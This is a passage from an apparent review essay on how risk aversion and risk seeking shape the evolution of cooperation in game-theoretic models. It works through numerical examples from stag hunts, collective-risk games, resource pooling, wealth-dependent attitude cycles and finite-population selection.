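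| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.08 → 0.25 | −279 → 86 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 0.25 → 0.46 | 88 → 34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 30.5 → 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 18.4 → 27.5 |

In the second row, the split makes a negative ratio positive without changing the average attitude. In the last three rows, splitting a neutral population into extremes moves the average weight towards 0.5. This helps cooperation if punishment is uncommon and harms it if punishment is common. At p = 0.5, the effects of the two halves cancel exactly.

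Yu and colleagues used p = 0.5 in their tests with smooth weights and kept the average attitude neutral when they compared positions on a network. This is the only combination for which a symmetrical spread of attitudes leaves the average weight unchanged. The tests could therefore detect the effect of a correlation between attitude and position, but they couldn't show whether the variance has an effect of its own.

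On a network, smooth weights change the covariance rule only by replacing attitude with weight, both in the average and in the covariance with h. The star result remains the same because the leaves still have no choice to make.

Exponential utility, which Nakamura uses, isn't linear in the risk parameter β either. Suppose a rare defector among cooperators earns 2 but has a 25% chance of a fine of 3, and a cooperator always earns 1. Risk-neutral copiers value the defector's payoff at 1.25, so defection spreads. If half the copiers have β = −1 and half have β = 1, they value it at 0.25 and 1.73, which average to 0.99, slightly below the cooperator's 1. Under weak selection in a well-mixed population, rare defectors would be at a small disadvantage, although the average β is still zero.

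### Diversity among people who don't copy

Results from models without copying also depend on the shape of the function that represents risk attitudes. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained 20 agents, which played in groups of four. Each agent chose whether to keep its endowment or put it into a common pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. An agent's utility was the amount it kept plus its collective reward raised to the power β. A β above 1 represented risk seeking, and a β below 1 risk aversion.

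"Risk attitudes and the evolution of cooperation on networks" drew each agent's β from a normal distribution with a mean of 1, the neutral value, and standard deviations of 0.5, 2 and 3. A larger spread led to more cooperation in all the games. But with a spread of 0.5, agents no longer converged on full cooperation in games where they had before.

Part of the reason is that spreading β makes the common pool more valuable on average. Raising any positive reward other than 1 to a varied set of powers gives a higher average than raising it to the average power. For example, a reward of 6 is worth 6 to a neutral agent, but 2.4 to an agent with β = 0.5 and 14.7 to one with β = 1.5, an average of 8.6 for those two.

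Whether this result concerns risk is less clear. Orzan and colleagues' learning criterion averages rewards over uncertain outcomes before applying the power, so β also measures how much an agent values the common pool. A normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 also produces a negative β 37% of the time. An agent with a negative β gets less utility from a larger collective reward, which is not the same as disliking risk.

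A sharper example comes from Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*. Each person chooses between an ambitious option and a cautious one, and meets a random member of the population:

| | The other is ambitious | The other is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambitious** | 4 | 0 |
| **Cautious** | 3 | 2 |

People choose whichever option has the higher exponential utility, given how many others currently choose each, rather than copying one another. In the example, 30% of people are risk-seeking (β = 2) and prefer the ambitious option if more than about 2% of the population chooses it. The other 70% are risk-averse (β = −0.5) and prefer it only if more than about 88% does.

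If all the risk-seeking people are ambitious and all the risk-averse people are cautious, nobody wants to switch. The average payoff is 1.97, slightly worse than the 2 everyone would get if all were cautious and far below the 4 they would get if all were ambitious. Everyone agrees that it would be best if all were ambitious, but they can't get there by switching one at a time.

The average β in this population is 0.25. If everyone had that value, they would all prefer the ambitious option once about 52% of the population was ambitious, and the cautious option below that, so the population would end up entirely ambitious or entirely cautious. The population can stay divided because its members differ in risk attitude, and no single shared attitude can produce that outcome.

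Mohammadi and colleagues also ask whether the division lasts if people occasionally choose the wrong option. As mistakes become very rare, a large population is divided almost all the time if the risk-seeking share lies between twice the risk-seekers' threshold and one less than twice the other group's threshold. Here that means a share between about 4% and 76%. Such a range exists only if the two thresholds differ by more than one-half.

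The average attitude matters so little in this model because a small change in someone's attitude has no effect unless it moves them past a threshold, where their choice switches completely.

### Payoffs that vary from one meeting to the next

*Heterogeneity in evolutionary games* (Amaral and Javarone, 2020) studies variation in how people perceive risks and rewards. Its model places 10,000 people on a square lattice, where each has four neighbours. Two cooperators normally earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, and the other payoffs are zero. In every meeting, the model adds a new random amount to some of these payoffs. These amounts average zero and are at most D in size.

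Without this variation, cooperation dies out at T = 1.04. They compared three ways of adding it:

| Payoffs that vary | Meetings affected | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagonal | between people with the same strategy | largest increase when variation is strong |
| Off-diagonal | between a cooperator and a defector | smaller increase when T is above 1, decrease when T is between 0.9 and 1 |
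| All payoffs | all | largest increase when variation is weak |

All three allowed cooperation to survive at higher values of T. Far from the point where cooperation dies out, the average payoffs dominated and the variation had little effect.

These simulations show what happens when payoffs vary, but nobody in them has a lasting attitude to risk. A person who overvalues defection in one meeting may undervalue it in the next. Nobody consistently values a payoff less because it is uncertain, and the variation can't become correlated with a person's position on the network. We therefore can't infer from these results what would happen if some people were always more risk-averse than others.

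They do help to show when averages are enough. Amaral and Javarone argue that in a well-mixed population, random variation in payoffs has no effect on average if the probability of switching strategy is a linear function of payoffs. In their simulations, however, it isn't linear. A person compares their payoff with one neighbour's and copies that neighbour with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−difference/0.1))

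If the neighbour earns 0.1 less, this probability is 27%. If random variation adds 0.2 to the difference half the time and subtracts 0.2 the other half, the probability is either 73% or 5%, with an average of 39%. Variation therefore helps a neighbour who is doing worse, and by the same calculation it harms one who is doing better. If selection were weak, the function would be nearly straight over this range and the effect would almost disappear.

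*Strategy equilibrium in dilemma games with off-diagonal payoff perturbations* (Amaral and Javarone, 2020) examined off-diagonal variation more closely, and its results are consistent with this. The variation helped cooperators when defectors were winning and defectors when cooperators were winning. At T = 1.04, variation of only D = 0.05 kept cooperation from dying out, and D = 0.2 raised the share of cooperators to as much as 40%. Cooperation usually fell less when T was below 1 than it rose when T was above 1. The pattern held for three updating rules. Normally distributed variation had a stronger effect than uniform variation, probably because it occasionally produces very large changes.

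But noise that helps whoever is behind can't be the whole explanation, because then making people copy less reliably would have the same effect as varying their payoffs. Amaral and Javarone found that less reliable copying helped cooperation up to a point at T = 1.04, but varying the payoffs increased cooperation further at every level of reliability they tried.

They propose that clusters of cooperators can build on lucky payoffs, and clusters of defectors can't, because cooperators support one another. They add that defectors get no lasting benefit from off-diagonal variation because it doesn't change what two defectors earn when they meet. But it doesn't change what two cooperators earn either. Main-diagonal variation changes both, and when it is strong it helps cooperation more than off-diagonal variation does. The cooperators' advantage must therefore come from another difference between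 the clusters, such as the higher average payoff that cooperators earn from meeting one another.

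## Games in which cooperation is the gamble, the insurance or the safe income

In the model of Yu and colleagues, random punishment makes defection the gamble, so risk aversion favours cooperation, as the mean-plus-variance condition predicts. Other social dilemmas involve different risks, such as that a partner may not turn up or that a disaster may strike a group that did too little to prevent it. Whether risk aversion still favours cooperation depends on which choice carries the risk.

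### Cooperation as the gamble

In a stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag, while a hunter who hunts stag alone earns nothing. A hunter who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is the cooperative choice and has the more variable payoff. If the partner hunts stag with probability x, the payoff from stag has a variance of 16x(1 − x), and the payoff from hare has none.

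A risk-neutral hunter prefers stag if 4x is greater than 3, so x must exceed 75%. Other attitudes change the confidence a hunter needs:

| Hunter | Confidence needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|
| Fully risk-seeking decision weights (A = 1) | 37.5% |
| Squared utility | 56% |
| Risk-neutral | 75% |
| Square-root utility | 87% |
| Fully risk-averse decision weights (A = −1) | 87.5% |
| Exponential utility, β = −1 | 97% |

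In a well-mixed population, x is the share of people who hunt stag, so the same numbers are tipping points. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the risk-neutral tipping point as the value of a hare divided by the value of a stag. Risk aversion raises the tipping point and so harms cooperation.

Risk aversion doesn't destroy cooperation that everyone has adopted. If all the others hunt stag, a hunter is certain to get 4 from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better whatever the hunter's attitude to risk. But risk aversion makes cooperation easier to lose by accident and harder to regain. Among 100 risk-neutral hunters, about 25 have to switch to hare by mistake before the rest follow, compared with about 13 if the hunters are risk-averse with square-root utility. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) notes that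 populations often move from stag to hare more easily than from hare to stag.

A single stag hunter has little chance of taking over, even among people who like risk. In a large well-mixed population under weak selection, the relevant average of x is 1/3, using the same weighting as for the complete graph, so selection favours stag only if u(4)/3 exceeds u(3). With squared utility, u(4)/3 is about 5.3 and u(3) is 9, so selection still favours hare.

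The tipping point depends on whether people compete with their own partners, as well as on risk attitude. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* examines a variant in which each person's competitor is always one of their k partners. A stag hunter who competes with a hare hunter then wastes one hunt in k. With four partners, that stag hunter averages at most 3, no more than the hare hunter, so stag hunting can't last with four partners or fewer.

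Ambiguity can also make hunters more cautious. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), players don't know how altruistic their partners are. This uncertainty can sustain cooperation, but a player who distrusts their estimate leans towards expecting a less altruistic partner, and this pessimism can undo the cooperation. In the stag hunt, a risk-neutral hunter who estimates x at 80% but acts as if it were 70% chooses hare.

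### Risk-taking that depends on past results

People may also take more risks after a failure than after a success. In *Risk Preference and Sequential Choice in Evolutionary Games*, Roos tested whether such behaviour can spread, first in a game without cooperation. In each generation, every agent chose twice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 8 or 0. All six possible strategies earned an average total of 8. Agents using one of them, RwS, gambled first, then took the sure 4 if they had won and gambled again if they had lost.

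The result depended on how strategies spread. When they grew in proportion to their average payoffs, all six did equally well. Under a rule called imitate-the-better, each agent met another agent at random, and the strategy with the higher payoff survived. With this rule, RwS grew from a sixth of the population to more than two-thirds.

RwS earns 12 half the time, 8 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time. It therefore beats an agent with a sure total of 8 in 62.5% of contests, if a coin flip settles ties. Under imitate-the-better, the size of a win or loss doesn't matter, so frequent small wins outweigh rare large losses.

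Variance can't explain this advantage. The opposite strategy gambles again after a win and plays safe after a loss. It has the same average and the same variance (24) as RwS, but it beats the sure total only 37.5% of the time, and it died out.

Roos then replaced the lotteries with two stag hunts against random partners. A successful stag hunt yielded 8 and a hare yielded 4, so the tipping point was 50% stag hunters. Populations starting with 3,000 hunters of each kind ended in full cooperation about half the time. Roos then added 30 RwS agents, who hunted stag first and switched to hare only if they succeeded. In 200 runs under each rule, cooperation won more often under imitate-the-better than under growth proportional to payoffs (p = 0.005). The test statistic implies a gap of about 14 percentage points.

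When half the population hunts stag, RwS agents hunt stag in three-quarters of their games, so an increase in their numbers helps stag hunters. In a typical successful run, they grew from 30 to over 500 and pushed the population past the tipping point. Their numbers then fell because stag hunting was no longer much of a gamble.

Because the population started exactly at the tipping point, a small influence could shift it. By Roos's equation for imitate-the-better, a share of stag hunters that starts at 40% falls to 35% in a single generation, and 30 extra agents could do little to stop that. The direction of the effect still fits the general argument, since cooperation was the risky choice and agents willing to gamble on it helped it spread.

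### Leaving for a safe income

Someone who dislikes risk may be able to avoid the game. In the model of Wu and colleagues, cooperators contribute to a joint project, defectors take part without contributing, and loners stay out and receive a fixed income. The project is more likely to succeed if more of its participants cooperate. If it succeeds, the contributions are multiplied and divided equally among the participants. If it fails, cooperators lose what they contributed.

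Suppose three of four participants pay 1 each, and the project triples their contributions with probability 75%. Each participant's share is either 2.25 or nothing. A cooperator ends up with 1.25 or −1, and a defector with 2.25 or 0. The variance is 0.95 for both the cooperator and the defector, and zero for a loner, whose income is fixed.

A risk-averse copier therefore lowers its valuation of cooperators and defectors by the same amount. If loners earn 0.5, a risk-neutral copier values the cooperator at 0.69, above the loner. With g = 1, the cooperator's value falls to 0.21, below the loner's, while the defector's falls to 1.21, which is still the highest. Risk aversion makes leaving more attractive without giving cooperators any advantage over defectors.

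In the model itself, nobody judges others this way, and strategies spread according to average payoffs. Loners can take over a population of defectors, but risk plays no part in this. When nobody contributes, participants are certain to earn nothing, so any positive fixed income is better.

The outcome then depends on how much a successful project multiplies contributions. At the lowest return tested, most starting mixtures ended with loners taking over. At the highest, loners usually disappeared, and cooperators either took over or shared the population with a smaller number of defectors.

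Wu and colleagues also found that harder projects can lead to more cooperation, provided that cooperators can get established. Groups with few cooperators usually fail, so defectors have fewer successful projects to exploit. The level of risk causes this effect, which would occur even if everyone were risk-neutral.

### Cooperation as insurance

Cooperation can also protect people from a shared danger. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analyse a collective-risk game in which d players each decide how much of an endowment to contribute. With probability p, everyone loses whatever they kept. The more the group contributes, the lower p is.

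If the endowment is 1 and everyone contributes c, each player's average payoff is (1 − p)(1 − c) and its variance is p(1 − p)(1 − c)². In the simplest version, p falls linearly from 1 when nobody contributes to 0 when everyone contributes everything. The group earns most when each player contributes half, but in equilibrium risk-neutral players contribute only 1/(d + 1), because each pays the full cost of a contribution that protects everyone.

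Hagel and colleagues then let players care about average payoff plus α times the variance, so a negative α means risk aversion. Solving their equilibrium condition for the straight-line case gives these contributions:

| α | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| −0.5 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Hagel and colleagues point out that risk aversion raises contributions by more than risk seeking lowers them.

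A contribution leaves a player with less to lose, but it doesn't always reduce the variance. If nobody contributes, ruin is certain and the variance is zero. A small contribution then raises the variance by creating a slim chance of keeping something. In the straight-line case, contributing more reduces a player's variance only once everyone gives more than half the risk-neutral amount. If α is below −1, a player facing certain ruin wouldn't make even a small first contribution. Here too, mean-plus-variance utility ranks a clearly worse option higher.

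In typical laboratory versions, the danger vanishes as soon as contributions reach a target, often half of the total endowment. Suppose each player starts with 1, everyone else has paid 0.5, and the group needs another 0.5 to reach the target. The last player can pay and keep 0.5 for certain, or refuse and keep 1, with probability p of losing it all. A risk-neutral player pays if p is above 50%, a player with square-root utility if it is above 29%, and a player with squared utility only if it is above 75%. This order is the reverse of that in the stag hunt because cooperation is the safe choice here.

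Contributing works as insurance only if enough other people also contribute. If nobody else does, contributing nothing is best whatever a player's risk attitude. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets the cost of cooperating and the danger change with the level of cooperation. In that model too, the population can always end up with everyone free-riding, and the initial share of cooperators helps determine whether it does.

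Zhou and colleagues draw the danger level for each game at random between 0 and 1. A group of six can avert the danger if at least three members each contribute a tenth of their endowment. Adaptive agents pay to learn the danger level and contribute only if it exceeds their tolerance threshold, so an agent with a low threshold behaves somewhat like a risk-averse person. Adding these agents to a population of unconditional cooperators and defectors raised cooperation when their threshold was 0.2, but generally lowered it when the threshold was 0.6 or 0.8.

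Part of this result holds by construction, because an agent with a threshold of 0.2 contributes in 80% of games and an agent with a threshold of 0.8 in 20%. Without mutation, adaptive agents were most likely to take over when their threshold was about 0.5, so selection didn't favour the agents who contributed most. A larger payoff penalty for observation lowered cooperation when the threshold was low, by removing agents who usually contributed, and raised it when the threshold was high.

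A tolerance threshold isn't a pure measure of risk attitude either, because the risk-neutral threshold depends on how likely a contribution is to be decisive. If an agent's contribution is certain to be decisive, a risk-neutral agent should contribute whenever the danger exceeds 10%. If each of the other five members contributes with probability one-half, the contribution is decisive only 31% of the time, so the risk-neutral threshold rises to 32%. An agent with a threshold of 20% would therefore be risk-seeking in the first case and risk-averse in the second.

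A contribution can also insure against unreliable partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) models players who dislike uncertainty about what others will do. More risk-averse players contribute more to a shared reward, and free-riding disappears above a certain level of risk aversion, though too much risk aversion lowers payoffs. In the stag hunt, the same dislike would lead people to hunt hare. The games probably differ because extra effort can partly make up for a partner who does little, whereas a lone stag hunter earns nothing.

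### Pooling gains to secure a minimum

Risk also comes from how often people get the chance to earn anything. Armas, Merbis and colleagues (2024), in *Risk aversion can promote cooperation*, assume that people want to secure a minimum of resources in a limited time. They argue that an animal in a harsh environment needs enough food for the next few hours or days and has little use for a high average over many years.

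Armas and colleagues model encounters like chemical reactions. Random pairs of players meet at random times, play a game and accumulate the payoffs. The numbers of cooperators and defectors stay fixed, and they ask whether any player would benefit from switching. A risk-averse player judges each strategy by the minimum total payoff it provides with a given probability, such as 90%.

In the first of three arrangements, cooperators share their gains with one another and defectors do the same. In the second, only cooperators share, and in the third, nobody does. If people compare average payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone defects under all three arrangements. If they compare guaranteed minimum payoffs, new equilibria with cooperation can appear, but only when cooperators share.

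We can see why by following one defector among nine cooperators. Using payoffs from Armas and colleagues, two cooperators earn 0.8 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1, and the cooperator in that pair earns nothing. Each person plays 1.8 games per unit of time on average. The table compares defecting with joining the cooperators:

| Choice | Average after 4 units | 90% minimum after 4 units | Average after 20 units | 90% minimum after 20 units |
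|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect alone | 7.2 | 4.0 | 36 | 28 |
| Cooperate and share | 5.8 | 4.5 | 28.8 | 26.1 |
| Cooperate without sharing | 5.8 | 3.2 | 28.8 | 22.4 |

After 4 units of time, defecting has the higher average, but cooperating and sharing has the higher minimum. The two minimums are almost equal after about 9 units, and by 20 units defecting is better on both measures, because good and bad luck average out over time.

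The variance of a lone defector's earnings here is about eight times that of a cooperator who shares, but only because the defector has nobody to share with. Without sharing, a cooperator would play as many games as the defector but earn 0.8 in each instead of 1, so defecting would be better whatever the player's attitude to risk.

Sharing also explains why the mechanism needs at least three people. In a pair, both people take part in every game, so two cooperators gain nothing by pooling their equal payoffs. With three people, each also receives a share of the payoffs from games between the other two. After 2 units of time, three cooperators who share can each count on 1.07 with at least 90% probability, compared with 1 for a lone defector.

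Pooling works better in larger groups. In a very large group, a cooperator's income is almost certain, and cooperation can have the higher minimum for about 20 units of time instead of 9. But this doesn't help cooperation get started, because with the same payoffs a lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing, so universal defection is still an equilibrium.

The model also assumes that every cooperator shares their gains. Someone who cooperated in each game but secretly kept their own, while still drawing on everyone else's, would have a higher income than the other cooperators. Risk aversion gives people a reason to want access to the pool, but no reason to contribute to it if they can keep that access anyway.

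## When risk attitudes themselves change

Yu and colleagues give each person a fixed risk preference. This simplification is reasonable if attitudes barely change before one strategy takes over. But if attitudes change as quickly as behaviour, the spread of cooperation can alter the attitudes it depends on.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues let people update their risk preferences as well as their strategies. Their population is infinite and well-mixed, and the uncertainty in payoffs is Gaussian, which means that it follows a bell curve. Yu and colleagues consider both features limitations, because real people interact on networks and much real uncertainty comes from what others do. (Their reference list gives the 2024 paper a title ending in "in a social network", although its population has no network.)

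### Reversing the prisoner's dilemma with Gaussian noise

Wang and colleagues find that risk aversion can reverse defection's usual victory in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma. Exponential utility offers a simple way to see when. If a payoff R is Gaussian with mean μ and variance V, then

E[exp(βR)] = exp(βμ + β²V/2)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives a utility of μ + βV/2. The mean-plus-variance formula, which is only an approximation for a rare fine, is therefore exact for Gaussian payoffs. With g = −β as before, cooperation in the donation game looks better than defection when

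(g/2)(V_D − V_C) > c

Suppose cooperators' payoffs are steady and c is 1. If the defector's payoff has a standard deviation of 1, copiers favour cooperators when g is above 2. This threshold falls to 0.5 when the standard deviation is 2, and to 0.22 when it is 3.

Gaussian noise is symmetrical, so it can't represent the rare, severe fines that deter risk-averse people in Nakamura's model.

### Why copying attitudes doesn't produce a cycle

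Wang and colleagues find that when risk attitudes can also change, a population can cycle between periods when most people are risk-averse and cooperate and periods when most are risk-seeking and defect. The condition above explains why cooperation spreads among risk-averse copiers and defection among risk-seeking ones, but the cycle also requires a reason for risk aversion to decline when cooperation is common and return when cooperation is rare.

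People pick up attitudes from one another. Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) report in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* that attitudes to both risk and ambiguity shifted in two experiments, with 40 and 56 participants. But copying isn't enough to cause a cycle if people take their strategy and their attitude from the same person. They choose whom to copy by payoff, so they are as likely to copy a risk-averse cooperator as a risk-seeking one. In a large well-mixed population, the mix of attitudes among cooperators therefore stays constant, as does the mix among defectors.

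For example, let c be 1 and let defection's extra variance be 4, so that cooperation spreads when the average g is above 0.5. If everyone has either g = 1 or g = −1, this means more than 75% of people must be risk-averse. Suppose 90% of cooperators and 50% of defectors are risk-averse. Then 75% of the population is risk-averse when 62.5% of people cooperate, so cooperation spreads above that tipping point and declines below it. If we swap the two percentages, the population settles at 37.5% cooperators. The population doesn't cycle in either case.

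On a network, copying also moves attitudes from one position to another. In a star with a fully risk-seeking hub and 99 fully risk-averse leaves, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation if attitudes are fixed. If people copy attitudes, the hub takes on a leaf's attitude the first time it updates. By then, on average, about half the leaves have copied the hub, so the hub has roughly an even chance of becoming risk-averse. The obstacle to cooperation may therefore last only a short time.

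### How wealth can complete the cycle

Wang and colleagues note that attitudes to risk may depend on socioeconomic status. If people become more willing to take risks as they become richer, cooperation can undermine the caution that supports it. Two equations are enough to illustrate this, although they are not taken from the 2024 paper:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(g/2)V − c]

dg/dt = k[M − (b − c)x]

Here x is the share of cooperators, g is the population's average risk aversion and V is defection's extra variance. People become more risk-averse when the average payoff, (b − c)x, is below a comfortable income M, and less so when it is above M. The constant k sets how quickly they respond.

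With b = 3, c = 1, V = 4 and M = 1, cooperation spreads when g is above 0.5, and risk aversion grows when x is below 50%. The population then passes through four phases:

| Cooperators | Risk aversion g | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 0.5 | People are poor and cautious. They copy cooperators and become more cautious still. |
| Above 50% | Above 0.5 | Incomes are comfortable, so caution fades, but people are still cautious enough to copy cooperators. |
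| Above 50% | Below 0.5 | People now find the defectors' gamble attractive. Cooperation declines, but incomes are still high enough for caution to keep fading. |
| Below 50% | Below 0.5 | Incomes are low and caution starts to return, but defection keeps spreading until g is back above 0.5. |

If the swings are large enough, g falls below zero and people seek risk. Each variable keeps moving after the other has changed direction, so the population overshoots the balance point instead of settling there. The cycle is longer when attitudes change more slowly. For small swings, cutting k to a quarter of its value doubles the cycle's length.

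These cycles continue indefinitely only because nothing in the equations damps them. If people also drifted back towards a usual level of risk aversion, the swings would shrink, and the population would settle into a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

*The development of risk behaviors and their cultural transmission* gives some support to the link with wealth. In its cultural-evolution models, learning strategies that preserve earlier generations' knowledge promote risk avoidance and do best in high-risk settings. Strategies that rely more on peers and young people's own exploration encourage risk-taking and do well in affluent settings, where savings and safety nets make mistakes less harmful.

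Risk attitudes may change faster in one direction than in the other. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Personal risk tolerance has sweeping implications for how societies evolve*, parents' risk tolerance passes more strongly to the next generation when wealth is low and the stakes are high, so caution can persist for a long time. In the illustration above, a slower loss of caution would give cooperation longer to spread.

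### When falling short encourages gambling

Hardship can lead people to take risks. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they expected to earn. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. A change in the reference point can therefore change someone's attitude to risk even if the payoffs stay the same.

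Dan's choice from earlier illustrates this. A cooperator earns a sure 8, and a defector earns 10 with probability 75% and 4 otherwise. Suppose Dan values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus twice its square root:

| Dan's reference point | Value of the cooperator | Value of the defector | Dan favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.84 | Cooperator |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.43 | Cooperator |
| 8 | 0 | 0.06 | Defector, barely |
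| 10 | −2.83 | −1.22 | Defector |

If Dan expects 7, the cooperator's 8 is a sure gain, while the defector might bring a loss. If he has come to expect 10, the same 8 is a sure loss, and defecting offers a good chance of avoiding it.

Reference points matter here only relative to payoffs. If everyone's payoffs fall by 3 and Dan's expectations also fall by 3, his choice stays the same. His attitude changes when his expectations adjust more slowly than his payoffs, for instance just after a prosperous population has become poorer.

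The feedback in the wealth example reverses if losses make people more willing to gamble. Defection lowers incomes, and people who earn less than they expected become more willing to gamble on defection. If we reverse the sign of the second equation to represent this, the population stops cycling and moves away from the balance point, towards either cautious cooperation or reckless defection. Changing attitudes can therefore produce cycles or lock a population into one behaviour, depending on whether losses make people more or less cautious. This response to losses could also change over time, since people who gamble to recover a recent loss may become cautious once they are used to having less.

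Attitudes that depend on past results can also spread by selection. In *Evolution of state-dependent risk preferences*, Roos, Carr and Nau (2010) find that such attitudes have an advantage over maximising the average payoff under every copying rule in the family they study, except growth in proportion to payoffs.

*Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* simulates a public goods game between generous, risk-averse agents and selfish, risk-seeking ones in a population whose size can change. The selfish risk-seekers can become the majority without driving the population extinct, and they do especially well when conditions are unfavourable. Because the two types differ in generosity as well as in attitude to risk, this advantage could come from selfishness rather than risk-seeking. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that risky settings promote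 caution.

### How selection can favour safety when nobody judges risk

Even if people ignore risk when they copy others, selection can favour safe strategies over risky ones with the same average payoff. This can happen when each individual's luck is independent, provided the population is finite.

In *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, Kolodny and Stern (2017) simulated a constant-size population in which half the individuals started with a safe strategy and half with a risky one. Each safe individual received a payoff of 10, and each risky individual received 5 or 15 with equal probability. For each member of the next generation, an individual's chance of being the parent was proportional to its payoff.

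With one safe and one risky individual, the safe one is the parent of a given offspring with probability 10/15 when the risky one is unlucky and 10/25 when it is lucky. The average is 53%, although both types have the same average payoff. The risky individual gains less from good luck than it loses from bad luck because its chance of being the parent is its share of the total payoff, and its own good luck raises that total.

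Kolodny and Stern found that the safe strategy took over in 53% to 56% of runs. They tested populations from 10 to 1,000 and found no significant effect of size. A standard approximation, which treats the change in each strategy's share as a continuous random process, gives the safe strategy's chance of taking over from a half share as

(1 + ρ) / (2 + ρ)

where ρ is the variance of the risky payoff divided by the square of its mean. Here ρ is 25/100, so the chance is 55.6%. The population size N is missing from the formula because two effects cancel. The safe strategy's expected gain per generation is proportional to 1/N, but a strategy needs a number of generations proportional to N to take over.

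The advantage fades when individuals take many gambles in a lifetime, as Kolodny and Stern also found, because good and bad luck average out. Ten independent gambles reduce ρ to 0.025 and the safe strategy's chance to 50.6%. This kind of selection is therefore more likely to act on rare, important decisions, such as where to breed, than on daily foraging.

Kolodny and Stern relate their result to the biologist John Gillespie's argument that selection generally favours strategies with less variable numbers of offspring. Hintze and colleagues, whose agents each inherit a gamble with an average payoff of 1, build on the same argument. In a population of 100, for example, one agent might have a 1% chance of receiving 100 while the other 99 always receive 1. The risky agent has a 99% chance of leaving no offspring. If it wins, it produces about half of the next generation, so its expected share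 is about 0.5%, half its current share of 1%.

Hintze and colleagues found that a preference for safe gambles evolved only in populations of fewer than 1,000, or in larger populations divided into groups of 150 or fewer. They suggest that life in small groups could explain human risk aversion. Migration between groups didn't remove the effect, because agents still competed only within their current group.

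Population size matters in these simulations but not in those of Kolodny and Stern, who attribute the disagreement to small differences between the models. Mutation is a likely cause. Hintze and colleagues let strategies mutate, and in a large population random mutations can overwhelm a selective advantage that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Kolodny and Stern's simulations had no mutation and ran until one strategy took over, which gave the small advantage time to have an effect.

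This effect is far too weak to replace risk-averse copying in the network models. Suppose fitness is 1 + δ × payoff in a well-mixed population of N = 100, with δ = 0.01 and a cost of 1. The variance of a defector's payoff would have to be about N/δ, or 10,000, to offset that cost, whereas a variance of 2 is enough for a copier with g = 1.

The rule that converts payoffs into offspring can also reverse the effect. Kolodny and Stern describe truncation selection, in which only the top-ranked part of the population reproduces, and argue that it may be common in nature. Female vipers and albatrosses, for example, breed only if they are in good enough condition, and in red deer a few males father most of the young.

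If half the population uses the risky strategy, a quarter of all individuals receive 15, half receive a safe 10 and a quarter receive 5. If only the top 20% reproduce, every parent is a lucky risk-taker, and the safe strategy disappears in one generation. If the top 75% reproduce, two-thirds of the parents are safe. With these payoffs, the risky strategy spreads when less than half the population reproduces and declines when more than half does. People who copy only the few most successful individuals would spread risky strategies for the same reason, even if they disliked risk.

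Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, find that risk-seeking strategies can also come to dominate when many strategies compete. They attribute this to the winning strategies tracking differences in average value more precisely and so making fewer poor decisions. The advantage may therefore come more from judging value accurately than from seeking risk.

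### When everyone's payoffs fluctuate together

Shared shocks can favour cooperation in yet another way. In their 2025 model of noisy environments, Wang and colleagues draw one random shock per generation, which applies to every interaction in a large well-mixed population. Fitness is again exp(s × payoff), and the share of cooperators, x, changes according to

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + (½ − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²]

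π_C and π_D are the strategies' average payoffs without the shock. σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the shock affects each strategy, after multiplication by √s. The last term is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so noise favours whichever strategy is rarer.

The reason is that a rare strategy has more room to grow than to shrink. Suppose the shock makes cooperators four times as fit as defectors in half of all generations and a quarter as fit in the other half:

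| Cooperators now | After a good generation | After a bad generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 17% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 83% |

This result differs from the earlier example of good and bad times, where the risky strategy lost ground even at a 50% share. In that example, both strategies had the same average fitness. Here they have the same average payoff before the shock, and fitness depends exponentially on payoff, so a gain in payoff multiplies fitness by the same factor that an equal loss divides it by.

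Risk-averse copiers favour cooperation only if defection is the more variable choice. But in this equation, it doesn't matter which strategy is more variable, because the difference between σ_C and σ_D is squared. Shocks that affect both strategies equally cancel out. In a well-mixed donation game, cooperators and defectors receive the benefit b equally often, so shocks to b cancel out and only shocks to the cost of cooperating have an effect.

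If σ² is the variance of that cost multiplied by s, cooperators and defectors can coexist when σ² is greater than 2c, and the share of cooperators settles at

x = ½ − c/σ²

With c = 1 and σ² = 4, this gives 25%. Cooperators always remain a minority because the noise must offset their lower average payoff, and it helps only the rarer strategy. In a finite population, one strategy eventually takes over by chance, so the mixture can last a long time but not forever.

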